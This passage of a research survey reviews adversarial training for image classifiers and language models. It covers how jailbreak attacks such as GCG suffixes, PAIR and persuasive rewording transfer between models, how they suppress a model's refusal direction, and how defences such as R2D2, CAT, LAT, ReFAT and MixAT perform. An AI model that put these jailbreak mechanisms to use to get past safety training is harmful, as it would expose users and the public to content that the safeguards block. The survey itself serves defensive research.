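The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because adding the fourth source changed both the diversity of the attacks and the share that came from the network being trained. It didn't add much diversity either, since all the frozen networks were Inceptions and ResNets with ordinary training. On MNIST, the effect of extra sources depended on the network. For one small convolutional network, adding one frozen model cut the worst error on transferred attacks from 29.3% to 17.2%, and adding three cut it to 14.5%. For a fully connected network,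 adding one raised the error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while adding three lowered it to 29.8%.

Some evidence that diverse attacks help comes from outside image classification. *CARE* (2024), which tests classifiers for security applications, compares training on attacks from different substitute models. The defence succeeded 80% of the time when the substitute was one simple neural network and more than 95% of the time when it was an ensemble of networks. But attacks that have to fool a whole ensemble are often stronger, so this gain could come from strength as much as from variety.

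### The NIPS 2017 competition

A larger test followed almost immediately at the NIPS 2017 conference, where Google Brain organised a contest in which some teams submitted attacks and others submitted defences (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 served as a baseline defence. In the first development round it ranked first of 70 submissions, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the attacks, against 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack.

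Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final defences built on it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) note in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that all ten top defence teams used ensemble adversarial training. The winning team, whose method appears in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), averaged the outputs of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. Each classifier had its own filter to clean the image first. The team had trained the filters on 14 kinds of stored attacks, most of them multi-step attacks on many models at once.

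The winner averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another team randomly perturbed each picture before passing it to the released network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including attacks aimed at the released network with full access to its weights.

### Attackers with the weights

Ensemble adversarial training doesn't stop white-box attacks, and it wasn't designed to. Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks, and single-step attacks preceded by a random step, were about as damaging to the ensemble-trained network as to the one trained only on its own attacks. Kannan and colleagues later ran white-box attacks that each tried to produce a particular wrong label. The ensemble-trained network kept 1.3% accuracy under the worst of them, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

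Results for cascade adversarial training suggest that stronger attacks from other networks would not have solved this. The method used multi-step attacks from other networks and also trained the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. Yet in the comparison by Athalye and colleagues, it was far less robust to white-box attacks than PGD training. Attacks on another network reveal only the errors it shares with the network being trained, but an attacker with the weights can search for any that remain.

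### Stronger attacks from the same models

Transferred attacks soon improved. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) presents a multi-step attack in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. The attack transfers to other networks much more often than earlier multi-step attacks, and it won the competition's attack track. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combines momentum with random resizing of the picture during the attack. This raised the average success rate against the competition's top defences and baselines from 66.4% to 73.0%.

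*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) also averages the attack over slightly shifted copies of the picture. Its best attack succeeded 82% of the time on average against eight defences, including the three ensemble-trained networks and the competition's top three. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) averages over copies at several resolutions. All these techniques make an attack depend less on features specific to the surrogate.

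A higher success rate could come from better surrogates or from a better attack method. Each of the two papers reports results for several methods on the same surrogates, so these explanations can be told apart. The table gives success rates in percent against the three ensemble-trained networks.

| Surrogates | Attack method | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
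|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four undefended networks (Dong and colleagues) | Plain single step | 27.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Same four | Best method of 2019 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Inception v3 alone (Guo and colleagues) | Momentum and resizing | 18.5 | 17.6 | 9.4 |
| Inception v3 alone | Best method of 2025 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 67.3 |
| Inception v3 and v4 | Best method of 2025 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 83.5 |

The attack method made most of the difference. With the surrogates unchanged, a better method raised the success rate by 57 to 66 percentage points. In the rows for Inception v3 alone, the better attacks still fooled all three networks most of the time, even though an ordinary Inception v3 was one of the frozen sources of the attacks they had trained on.

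Diversity therefore has to include attack methods as well as source models. Tramèr and colleagues varied the models that the attacks came from, but every training attack used the same single-step method. Adding more ordinary networks would not have fixed this. The later attackers were much stronger than the training attackers, so the theorem's condition failed without any change of model.

The choice of surrogate can matter too. Kannan and colleagues used an older multi-step attack but made it on a network that had been trained on multi-step attacks. Accuracy of the four-source Inception v3 fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspect the surrogate's training was the reason, since attacks made on adversarially trained models tend to transfer better. Their surrogate used logit pairing, a defence that pushes a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. *Evaluating and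 Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) soon reduced that defence to 0.1% accuracy with white-box attacks. This discredits logit pairing as a defence but doesn't affect the transfer result, because a surrogate doesn't have to be robust to produce attacks that work on other models.

Ensemble-trained networks have kept some advantage even against recent attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) allowed changes half as large as in the experiments above. Their best attack fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 79.0% of the time and the ensemble-trained version 68.9%. For Inception v3, the attack fooled the version trained only on its own single-step attacks 83.7% of the time and both ensemble-trained versions about 66%. Training on other models' attacks therefore still protected Inception v3 better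 than training on its own, but left it far from secure.

### Which sources to train on

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) revived the idea in *PubDef*, but they trained only on attacks from other models, used multi-step attacks, and chose the source models by how they had been trained. On CIFAR-10 they took one source from each of four groups: ordinary networks, two groups of networks adversarially trained against different kinds of small change, and networks trained to cope with noise, blur and similar corruption. They then tested the result with 264 transferred attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 attack methods.

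Under the worst of these attacks, their CIFAR-10 network kept 88.6% accuracy and their ImageNet network kept 63.0%. The best networks of the same architectures trained against white-box attacks kept 68.8% and 36.2%. The ImageNet network was 78.6% accurate on clean pictures, less than two points below an undefended network. The defence also worked well against attacks not used in training. Accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was 1.7 points lower than under the worst training attack on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. The test included methods from the same family as the 2019 attack.

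The type of source model mattered far more than the number of models. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption-trained source reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7%, and leaving out one of the adversarially trained sources reduced it by 28.5%. Using 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about the same amount. This fits the small gain from the fourth source in 2017, which was a similar kind of network to the others.

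Sitawarin and colleagues think their defence generalises because transferred attacks are more alike than researchers had expected. If so, it may not work against attacks of a different kind. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this on MNIST. Their robust network had an error rate below 5% on digits rotated by 20 degrees, but its accuracy fell to 65% when a multi-step attack followed the rotation.

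The defense is also weak against attackers who can query the model repeatedly, as people do when they try one jailbreak after another on a chatbot. With 1,000 queries and no access to the weights, an attack cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. A network trained against white-box attacks kept 67.3% accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues rely on other protections against such attackers, such as query limits or random noise. With added noise, their network kept up to 79.8% accuracy.

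### The argument in five premises

The case for training on other models' attacks depends on five premises. Each could hold for image classifiers but not for language models, or vice versa.

1. **Attacks transfer.** An attack made on one model has to work often enough on another. Otherwise the model in training already resists the borrowed attacks and has little to learn from them. Image classifiers clearly meet this condition, but they all learn the same labels from much the same pictures. Language models differ in their refusal training, and an attack on one developer's refusals might not affect another's.

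2. **Frozen attacks approximate the worst case.** Resisting the borrowed attacks has to mean resisting most of what an attacker could find in this particular model. For images this fails against attackers who have the weights. How much that matters for a language model depends on whether its developer publishes them, and on how close an attacker can get with queries alone.

3. **Diversity covers unseen attackers.** A varied set of training attacks has to protect against attacks outside the set. The image results suggest counting kinds of attack, not the models they came from. For language models, a hundred suffix attacks from ten surrogates might then do less than a few suffix attacks and a few rewriting attacks from one.

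4. **The measured gain is real.** A lower attack success rate has to reflect fewer errors, not weaker tests. The 2017 networks passed a fair test by the standards of the time, and attacks published within two years broke them. Refusals raise an additional difficulty, because the score depends on a judge as well as on the attack.

5. **The cost is bearable.** An image classifier has to label every picture, so the cost appears as a point or two of clean accuracy. A language model can lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more often, and the cost then falls on people with harmless requests.

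## Whether attacks carry over from one language model to another

Image classifiers share many of their errors, so an attack on one often works on another. The belief that attacks also carry over between language models dates mostly from 2023, when "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reported that suffixes found with GCG on small open models also worked on commercial models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If attacks generally carried over, a developer could collect them from public models and use them to harden almost any other model.

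### Suffixes on 13 open models

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open models. They ran GCG on the three groups of source models that had worked best in 2023, all made up of versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two early open chatbots. For each group, they searched for three suffixes, each meant to work on the same 25 harmful requests. Some of the 13 models answered many harmful requests without an attack, so the team measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the attack success rate.

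Transfer was poor and inconsistent. Suffixes made on Vicuna alone carried over to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and two of the three groups produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat. But on the six models whose developers had used RLHF or DPO for safety (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling), the average gain was close to zero. Two other search methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, showed a similar pattern, even though AutoDAN produces fluent text instead of gibberish.

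Meade and colleagues did reproduce some of the 2023 results. Using the original settings, they got similar success rates on four models, but three of those were among the models used to create the suffixes, so only MPT-7B-Chat tested transfer. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little to GPT-4 and none to Llama 2, which the original transfer results had left out. The original claim seems to have been true of some models but too broad as a general statement.

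Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes made on the more resistant models transfer better, using nine combinations of these models as sources. None gave consistent transfer, not even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But many of these suffixes barely worked on the models they were made on. On the larger Llama 2, the average gain was 4 points. Because such weak suffixes have little effect to transfer, the experiment mainly shows how hard it is to find a working suffix on these models. The team stress that transferable suffixes for them may still exist.

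### Refusals learned by imitation

Some developers teach refusals by supervised fine-tuning alone, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Models trained this way can look safe and still be easy to attack. Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it on answers from the chat version. The fine-tuned model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models. But after 100 steps of suffix search, the attack's success had risen by at least 40 points on the fine-tuned model and not at all on the chat version.

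Transferred attacks showed a similar contrast. The team tried suffixes from 21 groups of source models on each target and recorded the best result. Even the best suffixes had almost no effect on Llama 2 or Starling, but they worked well on several fine-tuned models, including Koala.

In the most direct test of whether preference optimisation makes models more robust, Meade and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data in two ways, by fine-tuning and by DPO, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work properly. If they are right, the robustness of Llama 2 and Gemma could come from the scale and quality of their safety training rather than the type of training. Preference training also didn't stop the suffixes from working on GPT-3.5.

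### Strong attacks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose two predictors of whether an attack will transfer: how strong it is against its source model, and how similarly the source and target models represent text.

To measure strength, they sampled ten answers to each attacked prompt, had a judge score each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful), and took the average. To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal state that each prompt produced. For every prompt they then listed the 100 others whose internal states were closest to its own. If G_A is the set of all such neighbour pairs in model A, and G_B the same for model B, then

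$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

If the two models' lists of 100 neighbours for each prompt have 50 prompts in common, the lists together contain 150 different prompts, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure from just reflecting similarities in how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 attacked prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They scored each of the 380 source–target pairs on how well a prompt's success on the source predicted its success on the target. Scores were always high for very similar models. They varied for less similar models, and some dissimilar pairs still shared many weaknesses. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A pair can score highly even if only a few prompts break the target, as long as those prompts were the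 strongest on the source, so the scores don't measure how many attacks transfer.

The two factors help explain the Llama 2 result. Two sizes of the same model are probably quite similar, but similarity does little to help an attack transfer when the attack is too weak to work even on the model it was developed on.

A correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also tried to increase similarity. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would still be able to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In the clearest of three cases, a Qwen model that imitated a Gemma model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about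 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59.

In all three cases, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, whether they were existing jailbreaks or new suffixes found by searching on the student. Since the student learned nothing about the teacher's refusals, Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general, not just gaps in their safety training.

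The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but it is less clear that the measured similarity is the reason. Distillation also changes a student's style and the kinds of answers it gives, and transfer didn't rise in step with similarity during training. The team attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer of the network. The result still suggests a possible reason for the success against GPT-3.5 in 2023. Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it was already a partial imitation of the target.

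### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

A more detailed explanation starts from the refusal direction, which researchers estimate by subtracting a model's average internal state after harmless requests from its average after harmful ones. Adding this direction to the internal state makes the model refuse even harmless requests, while removing it makes the model more likely to answer harmful ones.

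Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far a suffix moves a model away from this direction:

$$\text{push}=\langle a_p,\,v\rangle-\langle a_{p+s},\,v\rangle$$

Here v is the refusal direction, a_p is the internal state after request p, and a_{p+s} is the state after the same request with suffix s. The angle brackets denote how strongly a state points along v, so a large push means the suffix has removed much of the signal that leads to a refusal.

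Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench, and tried each suffix on the other requests. The push strongly predicted success. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by about 4 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. When they changed the suffix search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the push helps cause jailbreaks.

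Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. For transfer between models, the team tested only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama, the harder of the two to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, and suffixes with a larger push again tended to succeed more on Qwen. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama to show a pattern. Each model also has its own refusal direction, so the push alone doesn't explain why the same suffix should work against both. The shared representations that Angell and colleagues describe could explain the rest.

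### Why attacks on internal representations stay local

All of these attacks change the text. An attacker with the weights can also change the numbers inside the model, but such attacks rarely work on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two networks that give identical outputs but store information differently.

In a minimal example, two networks compute the same two numbers, a and b, from their input. Network A stores them as (a, b) and outputs the first. Network B stores them as (b, a) and outputs the second, so both always output a. Any change to the input text affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, A's output rises by 1 and B's doesn't change, because B outputs only its second number.

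Gupta and colleagues prove a more general result for networks whose representations differ by a random rotation. The harm that carries over is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√H of the original harm, where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, a common size for a small language model, that is 1/64, or less than 2%.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models using soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that an attacker optimises directly and places before a request. Soft prompts made on one language model almost never worked on independently developed ones. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and 12 copies at different stages of fine-tuning). The internal states of these versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for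 unrelated models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the soft-prompt search gave very different results from run to run.

Attacks on a model's text input can transfer to other models, but they don't always, because real models never compute exactly the same function. In tests of text suffixes found using pairs of models that accept both images and text, success rates on 14 other such models ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix. Rates tended to be higher when the models shared an underlying language model.

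An embedding perturbation computed on an unrelated model is close to random noise in the model being trained, so developers who want to use such perturbations in adversarial training have to compute them on their own model or a closely related one. Attacks taken from unrelated models have to be text.

### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues give a precise form to their distinction between prompts that exploit one model's quirks and natural prompts that work on many. Let q(x) be the probability of prompt x among the prompts that lead to harmful answers in human language as a whole, and let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the same probability according to models A and B. A prompt is data-specific if q(x) is high, and the overlap in training text should then keep all three values close:

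$$q(x)\approx p_A(x)\approx p_B(x)$$

A model-specific prompt is one that a single model associates with harmful answers much more strongly than human language does:

$$p_A(x)>q(x),\qquad p_A(x)\gg p_B(x)$$

A harmful question phrased unusually in ordinary words would be a data-specific attack, while a model-specific one would be a string of gibberish that happens to stop one model from refusing.

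Hu and colleagues tested transfer by making attacks on Llama-3-8B and replaying them on five other models: Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Zephyr and two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra defences. Prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in a likely prompt for a given answer, transferred far more often than GCG suffixes or BoN's random edits.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance. Nobody can compute q(x), so researchers judge whether a prompt is data-specific partly by whether it transfers, which is what the distinction is meant to explain. Fluent wording isn't a reliable sign that a prompt is data-specific, as AutoDAN's poor results show.

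A broader comparison by Xu and colleagues gives partial support. They made attacks on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and replayed them on three small or medium-sized open models. The table shows five of the 13 attacks they tested. The transfer ratio is an attack's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model.

| Attack | Method | Average success on targets | Average transfer ratio |
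|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Hand-written template plus token search | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewording by an attacker model | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| BoN | Random surface edits | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Encoded requests | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Attacks that use rewording transferred much better than random edits, as Hu and colleagues would predict. But the attack that transferred best includes a token search on a particular model, so searching doesn't by itself make an attack model-specific. Xu and colleagues think this attack succeeds because its template exploits a common tendency of language models to continue an answer the way it began. They didn't test GCG.

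Even with the best attack, more than half of the transferred prompts failed, although the targets were not especially well defended. A weakness shared by many models can also be almost absent from others. When Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Adaptive directly on ten models, it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six and at most 5% of the time on the other four, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini.

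PAIR's ratio above 1 means that its prompts worked better on the targets than on the models they were made for. Xu and colleagues attribute this to sources with better safety training than the targets, which fits the one-sided transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The ratio can be misleading on its own. Another attack, DrAttack, had a ratio of 2.62 but broke the targets only 11% of the time. Its ratio was high mostly because it rarely worked on the sources.

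### Transfer to and from hardened models

Adversarial training makes transfer harder still. One version of the small model Zephyr-7B was trained on embedding perturbations. The PAIR attack succeeded on 55% of 40 test requests when run directly on this version, but on only 15% when it used prompts developed against the original Zephyr. For the GCG attack, the figures were 12.5% and 2.5%.

Using a hardened model as the source didn't help attacks transfer either. Attacks made on two adversarially trained versions of Zephyr got the original model to answer 50% to 77.5% of requests, fewer than the 85% it answered with no attack. For image classifiers, Kannan and colleagues had found signs that attacks made on an adversarially trained network transfer better than usual. The Zephyr sample is small, but it gives no reason to expect the same advantage in language models.

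### What a developer can learn from a borrowed attack

An attack developed on another model can be somewhat useful for training even if it fails on the model being trained. It may make a harmful answer more likely, though not likely enough to appear, and training can reduce that likelihood. But training a model like Llama 2 on GCG suffixes from Vicuna would probably improve its refusals little.

An attack borrowed from one model that also works on another may reveal a weakness that many models share. Correcting that weakness could also protect against other attacks that depend on it. However, the same prompt can break two models for different reasons, so the weakness may not be shared. Developers can easily find the useful attacks by running all the borrowed ones on their own model and keeping those that work.

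Attacks seem to transfer more easily from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way round, so a developer with a weak model can learn a lot from attacks that break stronger models. Developers whose models already refuse more reliably than any public model have far fewer useful sources of attacks, and may have to find most of the remaining weaknesses by attacking their own models.

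## Training a language model on attacks against itself

Instead of using attacks from other models, a developer can attack the model being trained. The resulting attacks fit that model, and the developer can update them as its weights change. This approach is also closer to the min-max formula, in which the attacker looks for the worst input for the current weights. Generating text attacks takes a lot of compute, but researchers have found several ways around this.

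### Suffixes that change with the model

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG suffixes. Computing fresh suffixes for every training step would take far too long, so the team kept a pool of 180 attacked requests and improved them a little at a time. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw eight attacked requests from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each one against the current model, changing tokens in the suffix to make a particular harmful answer more likely.
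3. Update the model with the three-part loss (away from this harmful answer, toward a fixed refusal sentence, and toward good answers to ordinary requests).

The improved suffixes stay in the pool for later steps. Every 50 updates, the procedure resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Over the 500 updates, it selects each place in the pool about 22 times, for a total of about 110 search steps per place, compared with 500 for a full GCG attack in *MixAT*'s tests. Each training attack is therefore fairly weak, but the procedure keeps adapting the attacks as the model changes.

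The team started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used Zephyr-7B's training recipe, so Zephyr-7B is the natural comparison. GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Every attack they tested worked less well on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr-7B, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

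### Perturbed embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Xhonneux and colleagues, trains on embedding perturbations instead. The attack starts from the harmful request x and repeats this step ten times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every token } i$$

Here ŷ is the harmful answer and α is the step size. The limit ε is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Training then rewards the same three things as in R2D2.

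A variant called CAPO does without the ordinary requests. It compares the attacked model with the original model p₀, which sees the request without any attack:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal y_s over the harmful answer than the original model did. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, for example, the target is h = 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are about 7.4 times those in the original model. Going beyond the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting toward refusing everything.

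CAT protected well against suffixes but less reliably against rewording. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only fell from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, PAIR's success rate stayed at 40%. CAPO cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on Mistral-7B and 0% on Phi-3-mini. Running CAPO on a Gemma model without any perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gain comes from the attacks and not just from extra training on refusals.

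Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding perturbations and its resistance to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only about four versions of one small model, so it is weak evidence that one kind of robustness carries over to the other.

### Perturbed internal activations

A language model processes a request in layers, and each layer adds its result to a running internal state, the residual stream. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs this state. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part f, which turns the request into internal activations, and a second part g, which turns those into an answer. In simplified form, the two sides solve

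$$\text{attacker: } \min_{\delta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)\qquad\qquad \text{developer: } \min_{\theta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_s\big)$$

where L is large when the given answer is unlikely. The attacker looks for the small change that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite it. In the jailbreak experiments, training also pushes the harmful answer's probability down directly. The attack uses PGD, changes four layers spread through the network, and touches only the positions of the request, not those of the answer.

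Sheshadri and colleagues expected internal perturbations to work because later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so a small change there might have the same effect as many different wordings. They tested internal and embedding perturbations together on Llama 3 8B. PAIR's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3% and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training without perturbations also lowered GCG's success rate, to 3.9%, but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. The Llama 3 test doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation. A test on Llama 2 also tried embedding perturbations alone, and the combination was the most robust on average.

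The attacker's goal also affects how well the training protects the model. In earlier versions of LAT, the attacker tried to make the desired answer less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this protected the model about as well as aiming at a particular harmful answer against some attacks, but much less well against others.

### Removing the refusal direction

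R2D2, CAT and LAT all search for a harmful change. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with a change they could calculate. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's internal states. If r̂ is this direction scaled to length 1 and h is the internal state at some layer, the perturbed state is

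$$h' = h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

This deletes the part of h that lies along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), then h′ = (0, 2). During training, the procedure deletes the direction from the states of some harmful requests, and the loss is low only if the model still makes the refusal likely, so the model has to recognise harm from other signs. A second loss term rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests, with the internal states left intact. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the team recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

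The argument for ReFAT is that jailbreaks do much the same thing to a model. Yu and colleagues found that successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written attacks all shifted the internal states against the refusal direction. When they restored the missing component, the attacks almost stopped working. This is good causal evidence that the attacks depend on suppressing that direction. There is weaker support for their further claim that deleting it approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions for each request, but a direction that beats all 99 could still be much less effective than one found by an optimised search.

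Which training method works best depends on the attack. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time after ReFAT, compared with 45.7% after CAT, 39.5% after R2D2 and 69.7% with no extra training. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT again did best against PAIR (11.5%), but GCG succeeded more often after ReFAT (13.3%) than after CAT (11.8%) or LAT (9.1%). The largest difference was for an attack that deletes the refusal direction, which succeeded 10.4% of the time on the ReFAT version of Llama 3 and at least 36.5% of the time on the other versions. This is expected, because ReFAT trains the model on that same change.

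### Perturbations on top of reworded requests

An embedding perturbation stays close to the original wording, so CAT explores only the neighbourhood of each plain request. *MixAT* moves the starting point. If 𝓡(x) is the set of rewordings of request x, the set of allowed attacks is

$$\mathcal N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\big\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

The rewordings come from PAP, whose attacker model can use 40 persuasion strategies and doesn't receive the target's replies. The perturbation δ comes from the gradients of the model in training, so only this part of MixAT's attack is built against the model itself. By default, half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests, and all get a perturbation. The three-part loss is the same as before.

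To test whether stacking the two attacks matters, the team also trained a version called DualAT, which uses only rewordings in some batches and only embedding perturbations in others. In another version, they added GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training attacks.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

The table shows attack success rates in percent for 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The worst case also covers direct requests without any attack.

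| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Human-written | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 97.5 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
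| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but failed against about two thirds of the PAP attacks. MixAT stopped all the rewriting attacks and was weakest against GCG, but adding some GCG suffixes to its training mostly removed that weakness.

The LAT row probably makes that method look worse than it is. No LAT version of Zephyr-7B was available, so the team trained one with the public code and had trouble finding good settings. A second attempt reduced the worst case to 52.5%, but the model lost much of its general ability. On Llama 3 8B, where the team could use a version from LAT's developers, the worst case was 40%, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 25% for MixAT. The comparison does not include ReFAT.

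With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. MixAT's worst case of 15% means that attacks succeeded on six requests, though the paper's text gives 12.5%, or five. Six out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 29%, while R2D2's 31 out of 40 is consistent with about 62% to 88%. The gap between MixAT and R2D2 is therefore much too large to be chance, but the gap between MixAT and DualAT, six requests against nine, could easily be chance.

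The attacks are also random, so results vary between runs. When the team generated the attacks three times on the same CAT model, its worst-case rate was 70%, 40% and 55%, and the rate for PAIR alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT's worst-case rate varied much less, from 12.5% to 17.5%. Changing the share of reworded requests in MixAT's training moved its worst-case rate between 5% and 22.5% with no clear pattern, so small differences between versions don't mean much.

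A larger test used 240 requests and left out GCG because of its computing time. The worst-case rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The same attacks never broke MixAT on the original 40 requests, but zero out of 40 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the two results are compatible.

### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom but take longer to compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on short suffixes protects against long ones. They proved a theorem about a much simpler model and ran experiments on real language models.

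The simple model is a transformer with a single layer and no nonlinear steps. Its input is a series of N solved examples of a linear regression problem, followed by a new case for which it must predict the value. The attacker appends M more examples, each altered by a limited amount, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. For a model trained on M_train altered examples and attacked with M_test, they prove that

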